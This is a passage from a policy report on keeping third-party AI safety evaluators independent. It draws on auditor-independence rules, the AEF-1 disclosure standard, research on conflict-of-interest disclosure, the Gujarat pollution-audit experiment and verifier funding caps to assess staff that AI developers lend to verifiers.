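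The SEC applied Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X, which bars an auditor from acting "temporarily or permanently" as a director, officer or employee of a client, with no exception for minor help. At another client, KPMG continued to do bookkeeping and payroll work for some affiliates for about four months after becoming the auditor. KPMG had concluded that these services were too small to compromise its independence, but the SEC rejected this reasoning.

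At the remaining client, KPMG failed to notice that a financial firm it worked for had become an affiliate of the client. KPMG then provided that firm with 109 banned services, 13 of which were loans of staff. When KPMG reported the mistake in December 2011, the client's audit committee dismissed it as auditor.

The $8.2 million consisted of about $5.3 million in fees that KPMG had to give up, $1.2 million in interest and a $1.8 million penalty. KPMG neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to improve its internal checks and have an independent consultant evaluate the changes. The settlement covered all the violations together, so it doesn't show how much of the total was for lending staff.

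The SEC also looked at a more ordinary practice that is closer to a loan of AI engineers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, KPMG lent junior staff to clients for up to six months to help with tax compliance. The clients' managers directed the staff and evaluated their performance. The SEC didn't penalise KPMG for this, but it published a separate report warning that such arrangements appeared inconsistent with its rule.

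The report focused on how much control the client had over the lent staff. Meyerson (2014) explains in *SEC Institutes Administrative Proceedings Against KPMG For Auditor Independence Violations* that it made no difference that the staff were junior, that their tasks were routine or that the client didn't pay them directly. The focus on control helps explain why US regulators let a client's staff do routine work for an auditor but object when an auditor's staff do routine work for a client. When a client's staff give an auditor direct assistance, the auditor controls the work and can recheck it. When KPMG lent its staff, it gave that control to the company it was auditing.

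The same test is useful for evaluators who work inside AI labs. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's workspace and devices, so they look a little like OpenAI employees, but they decide what to conclude. Goodfire's work is closer to an employee's, because it helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. If OpenAI's managers also directed that work from day to day, it would resemble the arrangement that the SEC warned about. When a developer lends engineers to a verifier, control is split, because the verifier assigns their work but the developer still decides on their promotions.

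### The one-year cooling-off rule

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, set a cooling-off period for auditors who take senior jobs with a client. An audit firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent position worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began.

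If an audit manager works on a company's accounts until November 2025 and becomes its chief financial officer in January 2026, the manager's old firm can't do an audit of the company that begins in March 2026. The Act doesn't stop the manager from taking the job, but the firm loses a client and the company has to find another auditor. The SEC's rules under the Act extend the restriction to other members of the audit team who take a role overseeing the company's financial reporting, but exempt most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

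Even if the cooling-off rule applied to AI labs and verifiers, it wouldn't cover most moves between them. An evaluator who joined a lab as an ordinary researcher would not hold one of the senior posts the rule covers. The rule also applies only to people who leave the auditor for the client. A separate SEC rule bars people who move the other way from any audit that covers a period when they worked for the company. Under that rule, an engineer who left a lab in June 2026 could never help audit its work from that spring. An engineer on loan still works for the lab, so the rule would also keep them off the audit team. In AI evaluation, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard deals with recent employment through disclosure.

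### How the limits would apply to AI work

None of these audit rules applies to AI safety verification, so what follows is an inference from their wording. Under ISA 610, only internal auditors can provide direct assistance, and people with operational duties would ordinarily have conflicts that rule them out. The monitor engineer builds the system under review and would almost certainly be ruled out, and the logs engineer might be too. The table therefore makes the generous assumption that the developer lends people from an internal review team that reports to the board and didn't build the system.

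| Task | US rules | International rules | UK rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting logs | Probably allowed, if the verifier tests the result | Probably allowed, if the verifier specifies the query and traces some records to their source | Allowed only as evidence from the developer, not as the verifier's own work |
| Running an agreed test | Probably allowed under supervision | Allowed if the instructions leave little to decide | Not allowed |
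| Choosing the test | Not allowed, though staff could suggest tests | Not allowed, though staff could suggest tests | Not allowed as part of the audit team |
| Grading results | Allowed for clear-cut answers; the verifier decides the rest | The same, with tighter limits where the risk is high | Not allowed |
| Writing the conclusion | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The British ban on direct assistance is less restrictive than it looks. Audited companies still have to hand over their records, and their staff have to find them, so a similar ban at an AI lab wouldn't stop the logs engineer from exporting data. The verifier would have to treat the export as the developer's evidence and test whether it was complete, which the verifier should do under any of the three sets of rules.

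Even when a test has been agreed, its result may depend on the model version, the time limit and whether a crashed run counts as a failure. If the verifier leaves these choices open, the person running the test will make them, perhaps without noticing. Under ISA 610, the verifier would need to make these choices in advance, then rerun a few of the tests itself.

The work of grading can be divided much as the work on unpaid bills was. A lent employee could record whether the monitor raised an alert during each test attack, because the verifier can look up the answer. Deciding whether an attack was realistic enough to count is a judgement about whether the tests are sufficient, a kind of judgement that both US and international auditing rules reserve for the auditor. In the hypothetical case, that judgement about 40 attacks decided whether the monitor passed.

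The verifier could ask the monitor engineer for a written reason for rejecting each of the 40 attacks, before either side knew which ones the monitor had missed. The engineer could still misjudge an attack, but couldn't object only to the ones the monitor had missed.

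## The AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard

Regulators decide which parts of a financial audit a client's own staff may do, but AI evaluators have mostly had to write such rules for themselves. Their main attempt is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Unlike the audit rules, AEF-1 relies largely on telling readers about conflicts of interest.

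Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR contributed to the standard. Both have used AEF-1 in their own evaluations, so some of the organisations behind the rules on independence also have to meet them. This is a form of self-review, though evaluators know better than most people what conditions developers try to impose.

### How the clauses treat lent staff

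In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the clauses most relevant to donated staff time. Section 2.2 requires an evaluator to be able to state that the system provider (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. One item covers shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and a checklist question covers whether any "evaluation staff working on the evaluation" also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

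On an ordinary reading, neither section bars a developer from lending staff. One borrowed engineer in a team of seven doesn't give the developer control of the verifier, though a borrowed project leader might. The remaining safeguard is disclosure, and how much readers learn from it depends on the engineer's role.

| Role | Control (section 2.2) | Question about staff (section 2.4) | General duty to disclose (section 2.4) |
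| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconded engineer on the verifier's team | Not barred, unless the loan gives the developer control | Disclosed, because the answer is yes | Disclosed |
| Developer's employee who advises on test design for free | Not barred | Missed, unless the verifier counts advisers as staff | Should be disclosed |
| Developer's engineer who exports logs and explains systems | Not barred | Missed | Open to argument, since every audit needs some of this help |

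The question about staff fits secondments, but a verifier could truthfully answer no if its definition of "staff" excluded lent engineers. The accountants' new definition of "engagement team" similarly excludes internal auditors.

Advisers are even easier to leave out, though an hour of advice on what to test can change a result more than a month of exporting logs. For example, the Anthropic researcher who reportedly sits on SaferAI's advisory board would probably not appear on a list of people working on a particular rating.

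The question does not cover supporting engineers. In METR's summer inquiry at OpenAI, an OpenAI researcher helped examine the 18.8 million Artifactory entries. If METR had answered the question for that inquiry, the researcher's involvement would not have changed the answer, because the researcher was not on METR's staff.

The general duty to disclose potential conflicts could fill most of these gaps, since a lent engineer's salary and shares plainly qualify even if the specific questions don't cover them. But people tend to answer only the questions on a form, and readers who see a column of reassuring answers may not wonder what the form left out.

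### What the open letter adds

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 sets out five broader conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and links to METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters. But it also says that "far more work will be necessary".

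To keep evaluators independent, the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It says frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also says evaluators shouldn't accept "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on their findings.

A loan of engineers on fixed terms would pass this last test. It would start to fail if the developer extended the loan after a favourable draft or recalled the engineers after a critical one, because the labour would then depend on the findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering conclusions. A verifier that borrows staff needs the same protection for their hours. The developer could commit to a number of hours at the start and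 agree to replace anyone it has to recall with someone equally skilled.

Another condition is that companies let evaluators describe how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. In the hypothetical loan of two engineers, the verifier could report that the monitor engineer considered 40 of the 200 test attacks unrealistic and that its own staff disagreed. Readers could then see the dispute as well as the pass rate that the winning side preferred.

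The letter also calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which is more than Apollo Research gets under OpenAI's list of approved employees. The signatories cannot enforce these conditions, but an evaluator can cite them when negotiating a contract.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what the checklist can miss. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

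The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is around 27 weeks of one person's labour, about nine times as much as METR's pilot at Anthropic in March. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied internal records on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, along with free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. The interviews, and any hours that employees spent preparing the records, were donated staff time, but none of it would require a yes to the checklist's question about staff.

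METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

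When METR also included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Like the billing records in the hypothetical case, this comparison is valuable because it draws on something besides the company's own account. METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check and depends more on judgement.

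One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was accurate because the evaluator didn't yet work there. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is a link to METR's own disclosures in the report, so METR did tell readers about the conflict, but the checklist question alone would not have revealed it.

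METR has a policy of reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR must record the full details of a conflict and what the affected staff contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than the checklist question because it takes account of what the person did. An evaluator in job talks is a serious concern if they chose between 1.9 and 1.4 as the main figure, but a small one if they only formatted charts.

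It is unclear which finding an evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic would favour. Rapid progress might appeal to investors just before a share sale, while slower progress would make the company look safer. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Unwelcome findings are some evidence against bias, but they can't show what an evaluator who wasn't in job talks would have written.

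The redactions are probably a bigger obstacle for readers than the job talks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

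### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's post of 28 November describes the people and money behind the Forum's members as a network in which wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One example is the head of Guidelight AI Standards, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety projects. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which became the subject of the post of 3 December.

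That second post describes AEF-1 as full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one for the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. The length is a minor point, but the neglect of other fields is a fair complaint, since medicine and accounting have dealt with these conflicts for decades.

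The best-supported criticism is that the question about staff has no look-back period. It covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or finished consulting for it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't include the earlier job. In another case, a former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4o co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

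These examples show that relevant history can go unmentioned, but not that it changed a finding. Former lab employees are some of the best-qualified evaluators, and excluding them would worsen the shortage. A look-back question doesn't have to exclude anyone. Readers would only learn from the answer that an evaluator used to work with the people under review and may still own the company's shares.

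AEF-1's question about current employment has no look-back period, which also gives lent staff an easy way around it. A developer's engineer could resign on Friday, join the verifier on Monday and leave three months later with a strong chance of getting the old job back, and the answer would be no throughout. Auditors' cooling-off periods deal with such moves by imposing a wait.

Job offers are a related gap, as METR's assessment shows. Evaluation organisations constantly compete with labs for the same staff. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares, so an evaluator who moves to a lab may gain much more than a higher salary. Asking only about offers would not be enough, because the pressure begins during talks about a job, before any offer is made. A verifier could ask its staff to report any serious discussion of a job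 and then take those who report one off the sections that require judgement.

The complaint about competitors is right that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't mention control by its rivals. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which now monitors and debugs training runs at OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, section 2.4 requires Goodfire to disclose them in an evaluation under AEF-1, but section 2.2 doesn't rule out the work. Allowing the work seems reasonable if the stake is small, since an investor with a few per cent of a company doesn't control it. It would be much less reasonable if Anthropic could appoint Goodfire's managers, but nothing in the public announcements suggests that it can.

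The standard is stricter about competitors' staff than this criticism might suggest. The question about employment covers direct competitors, so a verifier that borrowed an Anthropic engineer to assess OpenAI would have to answer yes. Bak-Coleman also describes a useful rule from two American heart associations. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. A verifier could apply a similar rule to lent engineers, who could explain the monitor and argue about the 40 attacks but would leave before the team decided.

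Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In an invented example, a man leaves an AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an organisation to evaluate it. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity pays for the evaluations. The sister then offers her brother a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The general duty in section 2.4 surely would if the brother took it seriously, but a standard shouldn't depend on the judgement of the person with the conflict. But almost everyone in a field this small has a friend at a lab, so a workable rule would have to be limited to close relatives, people who share a home and perhaps recent managers.

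A company's investors could also influence evaluators by donating to them. METR avoids the most direct ties by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. But a donor who has invested in a lab without working there could still have an interest in the findings, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets such stakes go undisclosed. A verifier could ask its largest donors about their holdings, though a donor with only a distant connection to a project probably has less influence on it than an engineer working on it directly.

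Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish for future access. Section 2.2 doesn't cover an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back, because the developer needn't exercise any control. METR admitted that such concerns affected some judgement calls in its OpenAI report, but readers couldn't tell which calls would have gone the other way. The protection against retaliation that the open letter calls for would be a better response than more disclosure, if someone can enforce it.

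Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", because the two posts give evidence of relationships and missing disclosures, not of altered conclusions. But the narrower claim is correct. A verifier can answer the checklist accurately and still leave out a conflict that most readers would want to know about.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

A better checklist would help only if disclosure works, and the evidence is mixed. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each one briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could look more closely, suggested a figure. In one version, advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. In two others, they earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimators knew about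 this conflict in only one of those two.

Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure raised the suggested figure by about $4, but estimators who knew about the conflict discounted it by only about $2.70 more, so their guesses ended up higher. They also earned less than estimators who didn't know.

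The researchers suggest that advisers felt more entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that they also exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. An engineer on loan might likewise think, "They know who I work for, so it's fine if I argue my side." The verifier's staff would then hear stronger arguments for dropping the 40 attacks than if nobody had mentioned the conflict.

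Unlike these estimators, who could not open the jars, a verifier can check what it is told. If it knows that the logs engineer works for the developer, it can count the agent runs from the billing records instead of guessing how much to discount the engineer's figure. Most readers of the finished report can't make such checks. If they learn only that the developer lent two engineers, they can't tell whether a reported 97% detection rate should be 96% or 80%.

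Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found a more encouraging effect in *Nothing to Declare*, a set of three experiments. In the first, the researchers decided which advisers had a conflict of interest and which had to disclose their position. In the second, advisers could accept or reject the conflict, and some had to disclose their choice. In the third, advisers chose whether to accept the conflict and whether to disclose. When advisers could avoid the conflict, both compulsory and voluntary disclosure led more of them to do so, because they could then report that they had none.

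The two papers are compatible. Advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the conflict, so disclosure could only change how they behaved once they had it. The results suggest that disclosure would do most to reduce conflicts a verifier can avoid. METR could ask an evaluator to postpone job talks until after publication, or assign someone else. A verifier could also hire an outsider to write attacks in place of the monitor engineer. It can't easily replace the logs engineer, so it needs to disclose the conflict and also check that engineer's work.

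This effect also depends on which questions the form contains. If it covers only simultaneous employment, an evaluator has a reason to avoid holding two jobs but no reason to delay talking to a recruiter. Both papers used short tasks with small payments, and professional evaluators have reputations to protect, so the size of either effect in AI evaluation is unknown.

### What a disclosure of donated time should contain

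A useful disclosure would give readers enough detail to judge how much the donated staff could have changed each conclusion. The table's entries are for the monitor engineer in the hypothetical case, who spends three months with a verifier that has five staff of its own and two borrowed engineers.

| Field | Entry for the monitor engineer |
| --- | --- |
| Hours | 520, out of 3,640 for the whole team of seven |
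| Tasks | Helped to write the 200 test attacks; proposed dropping 40 as unrealistic |
| Employer | The developer, which pays the engineer's full salary and keeps the old job open; the engineer helped to build the monitor |
| Equity | Shares in the developer worth more than $1 million |
| Supervisor | The verifier's project leader assigns the work; a manager at the developer decides pay and promotion |
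| Findings affected | The monitor's detection rate, which is 90% with the 40 disputed attacks and 97% without them |

The entry on findings is the most useful because a reader who distrusts the engineer can use the 90% figure and conclude that the monitor falls short of the promised 95%. Disclosing only the hours would be misleading, since the engineer could have made the case against those 40 attacks in an afternoon.

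The verifier should name its own staff who had conflicts, but can identify the developer's employees by role, which helps to protect sources. A broad range is enough for equity, because readers only need to know roughly how much the shares are worth, such as a month's salary or the price of a house.

Small contributions don't each need a row. If eleven of the developer's employees spent a total of 60 hours on interviews and log exports, one combined entry could give the total and list the findings that depended on what they supplied. The developer would have to provide the hours, since the verifier can't see how long an export took. METR's report on OpenAI gives no such hours, so readers can't compare OpenAI's contribution with METR's own work. The form should also count volunteers' hours.

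Some conflicts appear only after the report is published. If the monitor engineer leaves to join the verifier, or one of the verifier's staff accepts a job at the developer within a year, the verifier should add this to the report, along with the date the job talks began.

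## Who pays the verifier: an experiment in India and funding rules for AI

Disclosing a verifier's ties to a developer leaves those ties in place. A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Four economists tested a version of this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the auditors became far more honest. Some proposals for funding AI verifiers resemble the Gujarat reform, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that changing who pays the auditors caused the improvement.

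### Pollution audits before the experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the later experiment had to hire and pay a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report it to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

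These safeguards achieved little. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000. So many auditors probably did not take them all. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

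### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of all 473 plants that came under the audit rules in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
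- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

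Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the honesty of the two groups.

### Effects on false reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% were over it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention.

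Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. They were evidently able to measure pollution properly all along, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

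About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the four economists' research network, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

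The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was just above the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest report. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

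### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment tested all the changes together, so the 80% fall can be attributed only to the package as a whole. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on each other. For example, a plant that chooses its auditor can reward a lenient one with repeat business, whoever pays the fee. An auditor on a generous fixed fee can keep the money and invent the readings if nobody rechecks them.

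The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no similar rise elsewhere. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed then. Tentative evidence also suggests that rechecks mattered. Recently rechecked auditors reported more accurately even at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

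Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the result, since audit firms working under both systems had the extra income but reported more honestly only under the new one. Random assignment and payment from the pool began together, so the data can't separate their effects. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled payment on its own makes auditors honest.

India's later reforms have relied heavily on random assignment. According to J-PAL, Gujarat's regulator introduced software in 2015 that randomly assigns auditors across the state, and the plants pay a fixed fee. India's national rules of 2025 also use random selection, and they bar auditors with financial, family or earlier consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit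 Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. Pooled fees would help, but they probably matter less once a company can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee.

### What limits transfer to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. They also measured results for only two years, and the people rechecking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

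The reform is harder to copy in AI verification. The colleges could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant, so there was something close to a right answer. In the hypothetical audit of a monitor, a second verifier could similarly rerun 40 of the 200 test attacks. If the original verifier had misreported 20 of the 200 results, the rerun would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. But nobody can remeasure a judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is low", so a bonus for matching the second verifier's opinion would mainly reward verifiers for guessing it.

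Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the experiment could use. If only two organisations can assess a developer's monitoring, choosing between them at random gives little protection, and both may hope to work with that developer again. Auditors also need time to learn how an AI system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must invest heavily in understanding a client.

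The Gujarat auditors also started from a very low standard. Many seem to have made up numbers, and money and inspections are good remedies for that. The evidence about AI verifiers points more towards softened wording and narrow scopes, so a payment reform may have less to fix. In the laboratory experiments by Moore and his co-authors, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their own side. Both results can hold if incentives mainly stop deliberate misreporting, while taking a side also produces a bias that people don't notice in themselves.

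Donated staff raise a problem that the experiment didn't test, because its auditors took their own samples. If the plants had lent them technicians to do the sampling, paying the auditors from a central pool would still have left that work to the plants' employees.

### Rules that limit money from developers

Verifiers have already adopted some of their own funding rules. METR does not accept money from AI companies or frontier lab employees, and relies on other donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. It has tightened its rules over time. In an undated and apparently earlier forum post, METR's Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes also listed free use of companies' models among METR's conflicting incentives.

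FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models for developers, limits how much money it takes from them. Its consulting policy, published on its page *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total annual revenue. The cap applies to all such developers combined and includes charities acting on their behalf, so a company can't get round it by donating through a foundation. FAR.AI usually charges developers market rates to avoid subsidising private companies, and it promises to disclose what share of its revenue they provide.

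The cap limits FAR.AI's dependence on developers but doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what it finds. FAR.AI may sign confidentiality agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential insights, and that it won't give up its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

Brundage and colleagues instead propose a limit on revenue from each client. Audit firms would avoid "material" dependence on any one client, meaning enough revenue that an outsider could reasonably doubt the firm's independence. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues don't choose a figure for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A verifier with five equal clients would get 20% of its revenue from each and exceed either limit. It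 could reduce the percentages by also working for smaller AI companies, or the field might need a higher limit.

They also want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose theirs. Lead auditors could keep indirect holdings, such as a fund that tracks the stock market, but should disclose them. Direct shares would give an auditor a financial reason to avoid an unfavorable report. With a hypothetical $1 million stake, the auditor would lose $50,000 if such a report lowered the company's value by 5%.

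Under this rule, a donated engineer who holds shares could join the team but not lead it. That may be too lenient. The monitor engineer in the hypothetical case never led the audit, but the argument over 40 test attacks decided its result. It would be safer to keep people with substantial shares, whatever their title, away from any judgement that could change a finding.

### Paying verifiers from a common fund

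Even with limits on revenue, developers still choose whom to hire. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the paper cites, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what large US companies pay for financial audits.

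Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund but that an independent nonprofit should run it. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate them after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

This plan would remove the direct payment from developer to verifier, as in Gujarat, though it doesn't specify random assignment or independent rechecks. If the Gujarat package worked because its parts supported each other, an AI fund would do well to include both. The AI companies would also pay for this fund themselves, whereas the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for theirs. A fixed percentage makes it harder for a company to cut its contribution after an unwelcome report, but if contributions are voluntary, companies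 could still stop paying.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, businesses that use AI for high-stakes work, and insurers. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A compulsory levy on the industry would be harder to withdraw than voluntary payments. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, since there is little evidence about how well these alternatives work, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026.

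| Approach | What it restricts | How it deals with lent staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Bars money from AI companies and gifts from frontier lab employees | The ban on funding doesn't stop companies' staff from helping with assessments |
| FAR.AI | Caps revenue from all for-profit developers at 10% of the total | The cap doesn't mention donated labour |
| Brundage and colleagues | Limits dependence on one client's revenue, and bars lead auditors from owning its shares | They could join the team if they disclosed their shares, but couldn't lead it |
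| Koivula and Tlaie | Stops companies from paying or choosing their assessors | A developer could still lend staff to an assessor that the fund pays |

### How a cash cap can miss donated labour

The figures in this example are illustrative. A verifier has annual revenue of $5 million, of which $400,000 (8%) comes from developers, so it meets a 10% cap. One developer then lends it four engineers for a year, free of charge. Each engineer's time is worth $500,000, for a total of $2 million.

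No money changes hands, so the verifier still reports 8%. If it counted the engineers' time as income, developers would be providing $2.4 million out of $7 million, or about 34%, more than three times the cap. To stay within 10%, the verifier could accept only about $111,000 worth of labour, less than three months of one engineer's time.

The result depends on how the verifier values an hour of work, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

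| Basis for the value | Per engineer | Four engineers | Developers' share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary the verifier would pay a similar recruit | $250,000 | $1 million | 23% |
| Fee for an outside contractor | $500,000 | $2 million | 34% |
| Salary and shares the developer provides | $1 million | $4 million | 49% |

The contractor's fee seems the best measure of what the verifier gains, because the verifier would have to spend that much to replace the help quickly. The developer's own cost can be much higher without making the help any more useful. This verifier exceeds the cap whichever measure is used, since it would stay within the cap only if each engineer's year were worth less than about $28,000.

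FAR.AI's cap applies to "revenue", which its policy doesn't define, so it is unclear whether lent engineers would count. US charities leave donated services out of revenue on their annual tax return, the Form 990, but their audited accounts generally have to include skilled services that they would otherwise have bought. The same four engineers could therefore count towards the cap if FAR.AI used the revenue figure from its audited accounts, but not if it used the one from its tax return. There is no sign that FAR.AI has accepted such a loan. It could remove the ambiguity by adding "including the value of donated labour and computing" to its policy, which would also cover free credits of the kind METR used at OpenAI.

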